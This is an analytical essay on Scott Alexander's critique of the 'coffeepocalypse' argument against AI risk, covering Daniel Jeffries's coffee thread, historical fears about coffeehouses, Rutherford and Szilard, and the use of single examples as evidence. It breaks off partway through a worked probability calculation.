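# Scott Alexander's critique of the "coffeepocalypse" argument about AI risk

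## The coffee thread and Alexander's post

The coffeepocalypse argument is that people once feared coffee, the fear was overblown, and so today's fear of artificial intelligence (AI) is overblown too. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist in the San Francisco Bay Area who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten under that pen name, named the argument and attacked it in an essay on the blog in spring 2024. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast released an audio version under the same title, *Desperately Trying To Fathom The Coffeepocalypse Argument* (2024), on 3 May.

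The fears in dispute are that advanced AI could cause catastrophe, up to human extinction. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement, signed by many prominent AI researchers, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Others in the field disagreed. Andrew Ng, an AI scientist at Stanford University, said he did not share his peers' concerns, as Fox Business reported in *Coursera co-founder Andrew Ng argues AI poses no ‘meaningful risk’*. Alexander takes the worries seriously and sides with those who voice them.

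A few terms recur in the debate. To steelman an argument is to restate it in its strongest form before judging it, and Alexander spends most of his essay trying to do this. A base rate is the share of cases in a group that turn out a given way. If 5 out of 50 alarms about new foods had proved correct, for example, the base rate of correct alarms would be 10 percent. A reference class is the group of past cases to which someone compares a new case. Choosing one is hard because coffee was a new product, a stimulant drug and a reason for strangers to gather and talk politics, and the record of past fears may be quite different for each of those groups.

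### Jeffries's thread

Alexander was responding to an 11-tweet thread that Daniel Jeffries, a technology writer, posted on 31 December 2023. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly AI newsletter, reproduced much of the thread in *AI #45* in January 2024. By then the original post had more than 800,000 views.

Jeffries begins by writing that coffee faced slander, legal attacks and worse for hundreds of years. Kings and queens thought coffeehouses bred revolution, so they shut them down and taxed, harassed or arrested the owners. In parts of the Islamic world, powerful leaders put coffee in the same category as alcohol and issued fatwas against it. Alcohol sellers, who stood to lose customers, fought it too. Jeffries says the fight was about power and profit.

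Coffee won anyway, and Jeffries generalizes from its history to technology as a whole. He argues that once a technology has triumphed, people born later do not realize there was ever a battle over it, or even think of it as technology. To them, a car, a refrigerator or a cup of coffee has always been there, like a tree or a rock.

He expects AI to go the same way. He thinks it is too important and powerful not to find a way forward, since every industry would benefit from more intelligence. He also expects "doomer predictions of the end times" to recede in people's minds as they use AI more. His stepmother already uses it to help with her writing and to come up with ideas for a raffle, and a friend's five-year-old daughter makes up stories with a voice assistant in her native language. In a decade, he predicts, children will use AI without thinking about it, and if anyone tells them there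 was once a battle over it, they will wonder what the fuss was about.

Parts of this have scholarly support. The blog article *Humans once opposed* (2016) reports that Calestous Juma, who studied resistance to new technologies, drew a similar lesson from coffee. Juma said that much of the resistance comes from people who support the incumbent product or make their living from it, and that a technology overwhelmingly superior to its predecessors will probably be adopted regardless. But he also pointed out that coffee took centuries longer to catch on in Germany, France and England, where people already had beer, wine and tea, which is hard to reconcile with a forecast of one decade. His lesson is also about who adopts a technology and when, and doesn't address whether the technology does harm.

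### The first replies

Most of the replies that Mowshowitz gathered in *AI #45* treat the thread as a claim about safety. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, imagined a parent asking a builder whether a new bridge is safe to drive children across. The builder could give a good answer by handing over the design and calculations. Saying that being scared of the bridge is like being scared of coffee would be a very bad answer. Yudkowsky's point is that facts about the bridge bear directly on whether it is safe, and the coffee story contains none.

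The political writer Matthew Yglesias objected instead that although technological progress is good in general, you can't judge a particular technology from that, because some technologies are harmful or need safety rules. He wrote that the same thread about coffee could have been used to mock people who worried about crack in the 1980s, or who thought that mass marketing the opioid oxycodone might have downsides. If the same reasoning would have reassured people about both oxycodone and coffee, it can't be used to distinguish between them. Another reply gave the example of radium, which companies once sold as a refreshing drink.

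Derek Thompson, a journalist, had met the argument before, at the height of the enthusiasm for cryptocurrency. He would replace the word "crypto" with a styrofoam cup with a string taped to it. In his parody, critics claim that the cup will not change the world, but critics also said that about the steam engine. The parody concerns whether an invention will succeed, not whether it is safe, so it applies to the thread's forecast that AI will triumph as coffee did, which Yudkowsky and Yglesias did not address. The fact that a successful invention once met resistance does not show that every invention that meets resistance will succeed. Jeffries has a partial answer, since he also argues that AI will spread because it is useful everywhere, but that reason does not depend on the comparison with coffee.

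Mowshowitz disputed the forecast. He could not imagine a world ten years on in which AI is everywhere and nobody remembers why it was controversial, even if AI turned out to be hugely beneficial and carried no catastrophic risk. He accepted that the technology would spread one way or another and that people born afterwards would be shocked that there had been a debate, but he considered it an open question whether those people would be human.

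### Similar comparisons by Ng and LeCun

Like Jeffries, Ng (2023) compared AI with past innovations that had caused alarm. In November 2023 he recommended the Pessimists Archive, a website that collects old news clippings about alarm over electricity, bicycles, elevators, radio and other innovations. He wondered whether statements about human extinction from AI would one day appear there too, once the current alarm had died down. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #45*, Ng also shuddered to think how much poorer and less informed the world would be if "Typewriter Doomers" had persuaded governments to permit only "safe" typewriters. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, rejected this reference class and called this a classic fallacy. He answered that a typewriter is a poor match for a forthcoming species that is faster and smarter than humans and could compete with them for control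 of the planet.

Ng's fuller case, which he set out for a forum of US senators on 6 December 2023, is more careful than his jokes. *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (Ng, 2023) describes AI as a general purpose technology surrounded by "vastly overhyped fears of catastrophe". Ng wrote that AI, like electricity, the internet and the internal combustion engine, has some nefarious uses and very large benefits. Alongside these comparisons, he supported regulating applications that can do significant harm, such as medical devices and self-driving cars, but opposed regulating the underlying technology.

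Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, has reasoned from history in a similar way. At least one blogger credits him with comparing fears of AI doom to fears of coffee, but only in paraphrase, and his quoted comparisons are with other things. In a public debate in 2023, Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, argued that AI is unprecedented because it could design improved copies of itself. LeCun replied that people had made the same argument about computers 50 years earlier. He also pointed to the Pessimists Archive and recalled the old belief that train passengers would be unable to breathe at 50 kilometers an hour. In June 2026, TechCentral.ie (2026) reported LeCun's view that American limits on foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models were like banning the printing press. He accepted safety as a legitimate aim but objected to blocking the spread of knowledge. Because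 that comparison was about access, his 2023 remarks are closer to the coffeepocalypse argument.

The 2026 dispute came two and a half years into the decade covered by Jeffries's forecast. Governments were restricting who could use the strongest models, people were arguing about it at trade fairs, and the fuss had not begun to fade. This does not refute his forecast, because coffee also faced bans.

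### Alexander's essay

Alexander opens his Astral Codex Ten essay with the general argument before discussing coffee. People keep telling him about a past worry that came to nothing, usually global cooling or overpopulation, and conclude that nothing will happen with AI either. He always replies that other worries did come true, and asks how we know that AI is not more like those. He reports that they seem surprised, as if he had betrayed them by spoiling a beautiful argument.

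Alexander asks how anyone can be "stupid enough to think this makes sense". He says he means the question literally, not only as an insult, and that he regards some of the people who use the argument as very smart. His tone mixes open contempt with real puzzlement, and the puzzlement shapes the essay, which is a series of attempts to find a better interpretation of the argument.

Alexander rejects two interpretations of the argument. The first is that most technologies do not go wrong, but people make the same argument about overpopulation and global cooling, which are not technologies. The second is that the world has never ended, so prophets of doom have a terrible record. But the fears about overpopulation and global cooling were that many people would die, not everyone, and events on that scale have happened, including the Black Death and the Second World War. The second interpretation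 also doesn't explain why the argument mentions coffee.

The first of these dismissals is too quick. It shows that some people who argue this way cannot be relying on a rule about technologies, but Jeffries still could be. His thread is about technology from its first line, and so are Ng's and LeCun's examples. The steelman that Alexander drops after one sentence fits all three best, although it would still need evidence that most feared technologies turn out well.

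Alexander next compares the argument to an absurd inference about halibut. He then asks whether he ever makes the same mistake, and concludes that he does, or nearly does. He had once approved of a story told by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who warns about AI, in which the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions just before another physicist worked out how to produce one. That story also uses one mistaken prediction to support a lesson about AI, but the opposite lesson.

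Three longer attempts at a steelman follow, and they apply to both stories:

- The single case might be an existence proof, an example showing that something is possible without showing how common it is. Alexander replies that this can only refute people who are absolutely certain, and few people are.
- It might be meant to trigger a heuristic, a rule of thumb that stands in for a full examination of the case. One story about coffee would bring to mind all the other panics that came to nothing. Alexander objects that people have also ignored many real dangers, and that nobody has shown which kind of mistake is more common.
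- It might be one modest piece of evidence in a larger case, much as "Russia has good tanks" is one small reason to expect Russia to win its war in Ukraine. Here Alexander's answer depends on how the speaker came by the example. If he went looking for it, it should change your mind hardly at all.

None of these satisfies him. In the heading of his conclusion, he admits that he does not know what these people are thinking. He can say only that his own side sometimes makes similar arguments and he does not notice at once, and he asks readers to tell him when he does it himself. In a footnote, he adds that the rulers who feared coffeehouses had good reason to.

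### Whether Alexander reads the thread fairly

Alexander warns his readers on Astral Codex Ten that they will find very little in the thread. In his summary, the argument is that people worried about coffee, we now know coffee is safe, and therefore AI will be safe too. Jeffries never states that conclusion. He predicts, at length, that AI will spread and that resistance to it will fade. On this reading, the thread is closer to Juma's lesson than to anything about danger, and Alexander has answered a claim that Jeffries did not make.

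The summary also leaves out Jeffries's explanation of why people fought coffee. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten proposed that such arguments really rest on a rule of thumb that threats tend not to materialize when the people who warn of them stand to gain from being believed. Another thought the target was expertise in general, but a third objected that Jeffries would then have looked for experts who opposed coffee, whereas he blames kings, queens and alcohol vendors. The first suggestion fits the thread better. It is also a more respectable argument than the one Alexander describes, because a wine merchant's warning about coffee is less credible than one from somebody with nothing to sell. To apply it to AI, though, Jeffries would have to show that those who warn about AI also stand to gain from being believed. Another commenter doubted that the pattern fits researchers such as Bengio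 and Russell, who understand the technology that worries them.

There is still good support for Alexander's reading. Jeffries writes about more than sales and habits. He says that predictions of the end times will recede and that children will find the old dispute crazy, and he presents both as people coming to their senses. He calls the earlier attacks on coffee "slander," which implies that the charges were false. He also offers the story as a commentary on today's battles over AI, and he means it to reassure readers. Mowshowitz also took it as a claim that AI is as harmless as coffee.

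Alexander's sentence is therefore a poor paraphrase of what Jeffries wrote but a reasonable account of what Jeffries wanted readers to conclude. It would have been fairer to say that Jeffries predicts adoption and lets readers infer safety. That inference does not follow, since people can universally adopt something and stop worrying about it while it harms them. The forecast also assumes the point in dispute, that the worst fears about AI are wrong, because children can look back in ten years and wonder about the fuss only if no catastrophe has happened by then. The history of coffee gives no independent reason for that assumption.

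## Were the past fears wrong?

The coffeepocalypse argument begins with the claim that the people who feared coffee were mistaken. Alexander disputes this only in a footnote, where he writes that the monarchs had a point because coffeehouse organizing went on to contribute to the Glorious Revolution of 1688 in England and the French Revolution of 1789. He credits the point to people on Twitter. If they are right, coffee is a bad example of a mistaken fear, whatever one thinks about AI.

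Alexander's footnote concerns only the fear of revolution, but some of the critics in Jeffries's thread objected to coffee itself. Most people today would say that those critics were wrong. Mowshowitz comes closest to defending them, arguing in *AI #45* that coffee does more harm than good because drinkers borrow wakefulness from the future and build up a tolerance. He doesn't claim that a ban would have been better.

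### What sultans and kings feared

Coffeehouses began in the Ottoman Empire, where they gave Muslims who avoided bars somewhere to meet. Anyone could walk in and order a cup, and Jessica Pearce Rotondi writes in a history of cafés for History.com that this eroded centuries of social norms. According to an article from the Folger Shakespeare Library (2021), artists, craftsmen, merchants and bureaucrats had lived apart until coffeehouses brought them together. Conversation there gave people a way to voice discontent with the state that formal prayers at a mosque did not. Rulers suspected sedition and occasionally suppressed coffeehouses, without lasting success.

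On 2 September 1633 a fire broke out in a café and destroyed a fifth of Constantinople. According to EBSCO's *Great Fire of Constantinople*, Sultan Murad IV took the disaster as a sign of divine wrath and closed every coffeehouse and wine tavern, believing they posed a threat of rebellion. He was also following a preacher who wanted a return to religious purity, so it is unclear how much of the ban came from fear of revolt. Coffeehouses did spread dissent, which supports part of his suspicion, but dissent falls well short of rebellion.

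The English case is better documented. Charles II took the throne in 1660, after a civil war and 11 years without a king. Brian Cowan's *The Rise of the Coffeehouse Reconsidered* (2004) traces the king's worry about coffeehouses to the start of his reign, when a republican club was meeting in one. In late 1666 the king discussed closing them all. His minister William Coventry talked him out of it, arguing that coffee taxes were valuable, that a ban would cause resentment, and that the king's own supporters spoke more freely in coffeehouses than anywhere else. In 1672 and again in 1674, Charles forbade his subjects to spread false news or discuss affairs of state, with little effect.

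On 29 December 1675 Charles went further and banned the retail sale of coffee, chocolate, sherbet and tea from 10 January. The coffeehouse keepers petitioned him, saying the ban would ruin them, and his legal advisers disagreed about whether he could revoke licenses that were still valid. Two days before the ban was to start, he gave the keepers until 24 June. Cowan shows that Charles still intended to close the coffeehouses, though historians have sometimes described the delay as a complete reversal. Charles extended the reprieve in July, let the trade continue in January 1677 on condition that the keepers refused seditious papers, and had his council consider another ban in December 1679.

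### Did coffeehouses help to cause revolutions?

The AI safety researcher David Dalrymple, known online as Davidad, replied to Jeffries that King Charles was right in 1675 to think coffeehouses allowed new flows of information that enemies could exploit. In the post, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *AI #45*, Dalrymple added that the Dutch used this weakness in 1688 to persuade English lords to invite them to invade.

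There is good evidence for the first part. Cowan reports that in October 1676 the government gave up a planned naval expedition against the pirates of Algiers because news of it had reached the London coffeehouses, where officials presumed the pirates had spies. A month later the secretary of state learned that two of his own clerks had been passing sensitive information about foreign affairs to coffeehouse newswriters. Earlier, during the war with the Dutch that began in 1672, an official had complained of pro-Dutch propaganda in the coffeehouses. Charles therefore had specific reasons to distrust the coffeehouses, beyond a general dislike of gossip.

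The link to 1688 is less direct. In November of that year William of Orange, who led the Dutch Republic, landed in England with an army of at least 21,000 and drove out James II, Charles's Catholic brother and successor. György Borus, in *Coffeehouses, the Shift in English National Sentiment in 1673*, argues that this could not have happened without the shift in English opinion from fearing the Dutch to fearing France in 1672 and 1673, and that the shift could not have happened without lively political discussion in coffeehouses. But the events under discussion mattered too. French troops had nearly conquered the Dutch Republic, the French fleet had given its English allies little help at sea, and the public had discovered that the heir to the throne was a Catholic. Coffeehouses helped spread this news, but so did pamphlets and handwritten newsletters, and nobody can say how opinion would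 have moved without coffeehouses.

Borus draws on Steve Pincus, the historian who has made the largest claims for coffeehouse politics. In a passage from his book *1688* (2009), quoted on the website of the British communist party CPBML, Pincus says that the post office, the coffeehouses and the committee rooms of trading companies kept the English well informed about foreign affairs. In a review of the book, Mark Knights (2010) says Pincus argues that 1688 was a popular revolution rather than an aristocratic coup or a Dutch invasion. Knights is broadly sympathetic, and notes that the historian Tim Harris also considers the revolution violent and popular, but he thinks Pincus oversimplifies the division between the two sides.

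Davidad's conclusion fits Pincus's account of 1688 better than it fits his own. Davidad describes an invasion by invitation, which Pincus rejects, and a handful of lords could have plotted that with the Dutch by letter. If Pincus is right that the public brought James down, the places where people heard and argued about the news were more important, and Charles had even more reason to worry.

Cowan is more cautious about treating coffeehouses as centers of opposition. They hosted parish meetings and local inquests, and magistrates licensed them, which is largely why they survived. He also rejects the flattering picture, associated with the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, of coffeehouses as places of calm, rational debate among equals. The historian Steven Shapin describes Cowan's later book on coffee as systematically skeptical of Habermas's claims. *The Coffeehouse Mob* (2006), a Crooked Timber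 blog post about Cowan's work, repeats his story of a 1683 debate in which an opponent hit the agitator Titus Oates over the head with a cane, and Oates threw hot coffee in his eyes. A room full of angry factions is closer to what Charles feared than Habermas's calm debate is.

In *Café Liberté*, Eddy Kyle Gilpin (2020) counts more than 800 cafés in Paris in the early days of the French Revolution and describes them as a network for spreading information and debating politics. *Cafés and Pamphlets of the French Revolution* places the best-known scene, the journalist Camille Desmoulins's call to arms two days before the fall of the Bastille, at the Café de Foix. In a letter to his father, reproduced in *Desmoulins on His Own Role* on the history site Liberty, Equality, Fraternity, Desmoulins says that he climbed on a table at the Palais-Royal and that 6,000 people gathered around him, but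 he names no café. The king's dismissal of his minister Jacques Necker had alarmed the crowd, and they might well have gathered without coffee.

Alexander claims in a footnote only that coffeehouses "contributed" to both revolutions. The evidence supports that claim, but not the stronger one that coffeehouses caused either revolution.

### Algon's longer list

*The Doomers Were Right*, an October 2025 essay by the blogger algon33, extends the point beyond coffee. It starts from a version of the argument that lists several past fears: that television would destroy the ability to read, that machines would put textile workers out of work, that coffee shops would destroy the social order, and, in Socrates's case, that books would weaken memory. The blogger replies that all of these things happened. Television and the internet damaged people's ability to read complex works, looms replaced textile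 workers, and educated people no longer recite epic poems from memory.

The essay is more qualified than its title. According to algon33, the critics got many details wrong, often relied on a general feeling instead of a concrete model, and underestimated the benefits, which made the changes worthwhile. They said coffee shops would destroy society when they should have said coffee shops would produce rebels. The list is also uneven as evidence. Few people would dispute that looms displaced weavers, but the claim about television and reading needs data, which the essay doesn't provide.

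One commenter objected that people had predicted the Rapture just the month before, as they had dozens of times, and were wrong each time. Opponents of gay marriage had also warned that it would lead to legal bestiality, and it did not. For this commenter, picking out the predictions that came true is no better than picking out the failures. Skeptics claim that people are biased toward apocalyptic thinking, not that technology has never done harm, and rebutting that claim requires unbiased data. Another reader defended the essay as an answer to the vague impression that doomsayers are always wrong, which a few good counterexamples are enough to correct. That defense seems fair, but it does not address the request for data.

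The most damaging objection is that the essay mixes up two kinds of warning. A third commenter argued that warnings of moral or social decline often come true by the standards of those who make them, whereas predictions that a whole modern society will perish have not. Fears about AI are predictions of apocalypse, but every example in the essay is about decline. The same distinction weakens Jeffries's argument. Nobody in his thread fears that coffee will kill everyone, so even if every critic of coffee had been wrong, they would have been wrong about sedition and intoxication rather than about apocalypse.

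### Why past fears are hard to score

One difficulty in judging past fears is that people can agree about what happened and still disagree about whether the fear was justified. In the early 18th century the royalist Roger North lamented that Charles had failed to close the coffeehouses, which he said now taught sedition and atheism in public. Cowan recounts that David Hume and later historians celebrated the same failure as a sign of English liberty. North thought the warning had come true, and Hume would hardly have denied that people criticized the government over coffee, but they disagreed about whether that was bad. Most people now side with Hume, so they remember the fear as foolish even though the prediction was fairly accurate.

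Later generations may also approve of a change because they grew up with its results. A commenter called Ad Normalis raised this problem in 2026 at Transformer, an AI newsletter. algon33 makes a similar point about books and other innovations, arguing that our ancestors would probably think our lives impoverished because we no longer recite poetry or sing together for entertainment. People who never learned to do these things are unlikely to miss them. That doesn't make the ancestors right, but later generations' contentment is therefore weak evidence that nothing of value was lost. Jeffries's appeal to children raised with AI has the same weakness.

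The Y2K fears are hard to judge for another reason. Many programs stored the year as two digits, so computers might have read 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent heavily on repairs before the date arrived, and little went wrong. Strictly, the warning was a false alarm only if the harm would not have come even without the repairs, and to know that, you would have to know what unrepaired computers would have done.

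Countries that made little effort offer a partial test. One commenter on the essay had heard that they avoided serious problems too, which would suggest that much of the spending elsewhere was unnecessary. Others replied that these countries used software that Western companies had already fixed, had computerized too late to have the problem, or had spent little because they had little at risk. A reader of Alexander's essay had expected serious damage in one economy because about half of its small businesses had done nothing, and he still did not know why so little followed. Another reader suggested that their suppliers had fixed the software for them.

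On this evidence, the predictions of mass death and destruction look exaggerated, as do the claims in late 1999 that it was too late to repair the systems. The narrower warning that particular programs would fail is much harder to dismiss, because engineers could often test it by setting a computer's clock to just before midnight on 31 December 1999 and waiting.

Commercial rivalry makes it even harder to judge whether a past fear was wrong. In the late 1880s Thomas Edison, whose company supplied direct current, campaigned against the alternating current sold by his competitor George Westinghouse. He warned that it would kill people, and an ally, Harold Brown, electrocuted dogs in public to prove it. High-voltage wires were in fact killing people, and New York began to remove unsafe overhead lines after a lineman died on them in 1889. But because alternating current won and now supplies homes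 almost everywhere, the story looks like Jeffries's account of alcohol sellers slandering coffee. Edison's motive is a reason to check his claims carefully, but it doesn't show whether the wires were dangerous.

### What is left of the coffee example

The political fear of coffee was at least partly right, so coffee is a poor example of a false alarm. Jeffries could repair his argument by using a different example, such as LeCun's. The fear that train passengers would suffocate was simply wrong, and showing this doesn't require settling a debate about 1688. Alexander's footnote therefore rules out the coffee example but doesn't refute the argument, which requires only one mistaken fear as its starting point.

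Charles's good judgment about coffeehouses doesn't make the fear of AI more credible either. Whether he was right to fear that his subjects would talk themselves into rebellion depended on what happened in 17th-century England, which is no evidence about whether engineers can control a machine more capable than they are. In *AI #45*, Mowshowitz is tempted by the parallel between 1688 and AI, which he calls "a little bit on the nose." He retells 1688 as the story of a group who used new information and new tools to outmaneuver a stronger opponent, and then handed much of the future to an outsider they had invited in.

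## What one failed fear can show

Even if people were wrong to fear coffee and to expect train passengers to suffocate, the coffeepocalypse argument still needs a further step to get from those mistakes to a conclusion about AI.

### The halibut parody

The coffee argument is that AI won't cause lots of problems because somebody once wrongly thought coffee would. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander compares this to arguing that AI is a kind of fish because somebody once wrongly thought halibut weren't. He writes that nobody would take the halibut argument seriously, and asks why substituting coffee makes it more credible.

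Philosophers call this technique "proving too much." It shows that reasoning is bad by showing that the same reasoning would also establish something absurd. Alexander had praised Stuart Russell's skill at it in *Book Review* (2020), a review of Russell's *Human Compatible* on his earlier blog, Slate Star Codex. Russell used it against the claim that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions. By that reasoning, humans are not smarter than chimpanzees either, even though humans have power over them.

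The parody shows that the conclusion about AI doesn't follow from the story about coffee, but the story could still be relevant. People who deny that AI is a fish aren't repeating the mistake about halibut, whereas people who fear AI might be repeating the mistake about coffee if both fears come from a general tendency to exaggerate the dangers of new things. One case can't establish that this tendency exists, though.

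One commenter on Astral Codex Ten described another way an old example can be relevant. When a teacher says that children today are not all right, somebody often quotes Plato complaining about the young. The commenter said this need not be halibut reasoning, because the old complaint sounds so much like the modern one that readers can't tell them apart. That suggests older people always see the young this way, whatever the young are like. Others replied that the quotation is fake and that the claim needs many more data points. Coffee fits this pattern poorly, since the old complaints about it sound nothing like today's warnings about AI.

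### Rutherford, Szilard and Russell

Alexander examines an argument from his own side, a story that Russell often tells. Russell told it in a 2021 BBC Reith Lecture, which the Scottish newspaper *The Herald* reported. On 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the era, said that anyone who looked to the transformation of atoms for power was talking moonshine. The next morning Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist and refugee, read the remark in *The Times*, went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which each reaction releases neutrons that set off more reactions. Russell said the problem had gone "from impossible to essentially solved in less than 24 hours." He concluded that betting against human ingenuity is foolhardy when our future is at stake.

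Alexander had thought this was a cute and helpful warning against being too sure that superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) is impossible. He now offers a hostile paraphrase: at least one thing turned out to be possible, so superintelligent AI is possible too. He can't see how that is better than the coffee argument, or even the halibut argument.

The evidence mostly supports the dates in Russell's story. *Splitting the Atom* (1933), a short item in New Zealand's Ashburton Guardian, reports the speech and the word "moonshine" in a London dispatch of 11 September. *The Times* published its account on the 12th, and the historian Richard Rhodes dates Szilard's idea to the same day. Szilard remembered waiting for a traffic light to change, but placed the episode somewhere between August and October. In *Leo Szilard*, Hargittai says only that it happened one day in September. A gap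 of less than 24 hours between the speech and Szilard's idea is therefore plausible but not certain.

Russell's words "impossible" and "solved" are harder to defend. *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on the physics blog Backreaction, quotes the *Times* report, in which Rutherford was discussing reactions set off by a beam of protons. He correctly called this a very poor and inefficient way of producing energy. His "moonshine" remark was broader, but according to another record of the speech, he said only that atomic energy was unlikely ever to be used commercially. Alexander's version, in which Rutherford declared nuclear chain reactions impossible, is further from the record, since Szilard had not yet thought of a nuclear chain reaction.

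Szilard may have come up with his idea in less than a day, but he had no material to make it work. He needed an element that would give off two neutrons for each one it absorbed. He considered beryllium and iodine, but neither would have worked. On his blog Restricted Data, the historian Alex Wellerstein points out that nobody discovered nuclear fission until late 1938. Physicists in Paris and New York found in 1939 that splitting uranium releases the neutrons a chain reaction needs, and the first reactor ran in Chicago in December 1942, nine years after Szilard had the idea.

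Rutherford may not have been mistaken. Backreaction also reports the historian John Jenkin's argument that Rutherford knew neutrons might release nuclear energy and hid his expectations to delay a terrible new weapon. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* likewise describes his fear that people would unleash this energy before they had learned to live in peace. One of the blog's readers doubted that an ambitious scientist would suppress a discovery for such reasons. If Jenkin is right, Rutherford misled the public about atomic power but did not misjudge it. Russell would then have chosen a poor example of a mistaken dismissal, much as Jeffries chose a poor example of a false alarm.

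Szilard had his idea soon after Rutherford's remark because the remark set him thinking, so the short gap between them doesn't suggest that confident dismissals are usually about to fail. According to The New York Review of Books, Szilard objected that not even Rutherford could tell what other people would come up with. This lesson is more modest than Russell's, and better, because it gives a reason to distrust one kind of forecast. An expert who can judge existing methods still can't judge those that nobody has thought of.

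Russell has sometimes made only a modest claim. In his essay *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), he told the story in reply to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who had suggested that such AI might be centuries away. Russell wrote that none of this proves AI will end the world, and that he needed only a convincing argument that the chance is more than infinitesimal. Alexander's hostile paraphrase doesn't fit that claim.

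### One case as an existence proof

Alexander's best explanation of why he liked Russell's story is that it works as an existence proof. It shows that people have been wrong to call something impossible, so someone who thinks superintelligence is impossible should at least allow that it could happen. The coffee story can be used in the same way against someone who is sure that AI is dangerous, because it shows that people have been sure of a danger before and been wrong.

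Alexander objects that an example of an unfounded fear refutes only people who are absolutely certain of disaster, and he writes on Astral Codex Ten that it is uncharitable to assume your opponent is one of them. In 2023 he himself put the chance that AI would cause human extinction at 33 percent, so he already thought humanity would probably survive. His estimate had already allowed for the fact that some fears prove unfounded.

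Russell had a better target than Jeffries did. His 2019 article, *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, quotes a report by a group of AI researchers who wrote that superhuman robots were not on the horizon "or probably even possible." He complains that they gave no argument or evidence. A reminder that experts have misjudged such questions is a fair reply to people who come that close to declaring something impossible. But "probably" means they did not rule it out, and the reminder gives no reason to think that superintelligence in particular is possible.

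The same article ridicules the opposite argument. Russell says some remarks hardly merit refutation, including the claim that machines have never killed millions of people and so, by induction, never will. He also mentions the argument that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and didn't take over the world. His position is consistent if he uses Rutherford only to argue against certainty. His opponents use the past to establish that something will not happen, which takes far more evidence.

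One case may not justify even a call for humility. Alexander gives the example of a lottery. If you doubt that you will win, nobody can prove you wrong, even "in a weak, probabilistic way," by pointing to someone who did, and you can stay as confident as you like. Someone wins most lotteries, so you would expect to hear about a winner even if your own chance were one in many millions. Hearing about one therefore gives you no reason to revise that figure.

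The comparison between AI and a lottery is imperfect, because a lottery player can calculate the odds and nobody can do that for AI. People who rely on expert judgment instead of known odds ought to trust it somewhat less when they learn that experts have been badly wrong. How much less depends on how often experts are wrong, which nobody can work out from one famous mistake.

### Uncertainty and tiny chances

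After an existence proof, both sides can agree that the future is uncertain and still disagree about what to do. Alexander had already argued about this with Tyler Cowen, an economist who writes the blog Marginal Revolution. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a 2023 Astral Codex Ten post, he describes the fallacy of reasoning that because we have no idea what will happen, it will be fine.

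Cowen argued that nobody foresaw the long-term effects of the printing press or fossil fuels, and that nobody can foresee those of AI. He called extinction a "distant possibility," but said the same of every other future anyone might imagine, and concluded that we should go ahead with AI. He also joked about what critics of fire might have said, and noted that using fire had been good on balance.

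Alexander looks for a stronger version of this and rejects three:

- Very few things could kill humanity, so without a strong argument we should keep our estimate very low. Alexander asks us to imagine that astronomers spot a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Nothing like it has happened before, so there is no record to supply a low figure.
- There are perhaps 100 possible outcomes and extinction is only one of them, so its chance is 1 percent. But the aliens might be scientists, missionaries or traders, and inventing more stories about them doesn't make the ship any safer. The outcomes on such a list are not equally likely.
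- Nobody has proved the danger, so we should treat it as zero. Alexander recalls doctors who said early in 2020 that there was no evidence the new coronavirus spread between people, when nobody had yet studied the question.

These replies are convincing, but they leave out Cowen's most interesting point. He thinks destruction is easier to describe than a future in which society stays intact, so people who argue about AI for long enough talk themselves into pessimism. That is a reason to discount some gloomy forecasts, but not to expect safety. Alexander also goes too far when he says that total uncertainty about a statement means giving it a probability of 50 percent. Extinction, a golden age and a world much like today's can't each have a 50 percent chance. His own objection to counting scenarios applies here too, because the probability of each outcome would depend on how you divide up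 the possibilities.

The opposite mistake is to treat any chance of disaster as decisive. Alexander notes in the coffee essay that some people multiply even a 1 percent chance by the size of the disaster and end up very concerned. With 8 billion people alive, a 1 percent chance of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths, which most people would think worth preventing. But if you also count the vast number of people who might live in the future, a one-in-a-trillion chance can outweigh every ordinary concern. Philosophers call this Pascalian reasoning, after Blaise Pascal, who argued that the chance of an infinite reward makes it rational to bet on God. Alexander admits that nobody has a good theory of where Pascalian reasoning begins.

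Russell's phrase "more than infinitesimal" comes close to that. A 1939 exchange between physicists shows why the actual number matters. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reports that Enrico Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility." Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, and Fermi said 10 percent. Rabi objected that 10 percent is not remote. Alexander similarly asks Cowen whether "distant" means 33 percent, 5 percent or 1 percent.

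Skeptics use vague words too. One reader of the reply to Cowen explained on Astral Codex Ten that people who put the risk at zero usually mean that it is too low to matter. The Rutherford and coffee examples can't settle whether they are right, because an example that shows only that something is possible is as consistent with a 10 percent chance as with a one-in-a-billion chance.

### Good tanks

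Alexander uses a comparison with Russia's tanks to discuss how small pieces of evidence add up. Good tanks alone don't prove that Russia will win, since Ukraine may be better at other things. But any case for a Russian victory has to consist of facts like this one, so together they must be able to support that conclusion.

Alexander answers that the speaker is assuming, without saying so, that other things are roughly equal. If Russia had three times as many soldiers and better generals, you would have trouble naming a Ukrainian advantage that made up for both. A writer who has argued the whole case elsewhere can also reasonably devote one article to the tanks and ask readers to change their minds a little.

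But he then supposes that 100 things matter as much as tanks. If the two sides are fairly even, each is bound to have an advantage in some of them, so you already knew that Russia had at least one. If the speaker searched for Russian advantages and chose tanks, you have learned almost nothing. If the speaker came across the tanks by chance, you have learned the result of one randomly chosen comparison, which is slight evidence for Russia.

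### The difference in numbers

The same distinction applies to coffee, and a calculation with invented figures illustrates how large it is. Suppose 80 percent of fears prove unfounded if the claim that fears are usually unfounded is true, and 40 percent do if it is false. You start with even odds that the claim is true.

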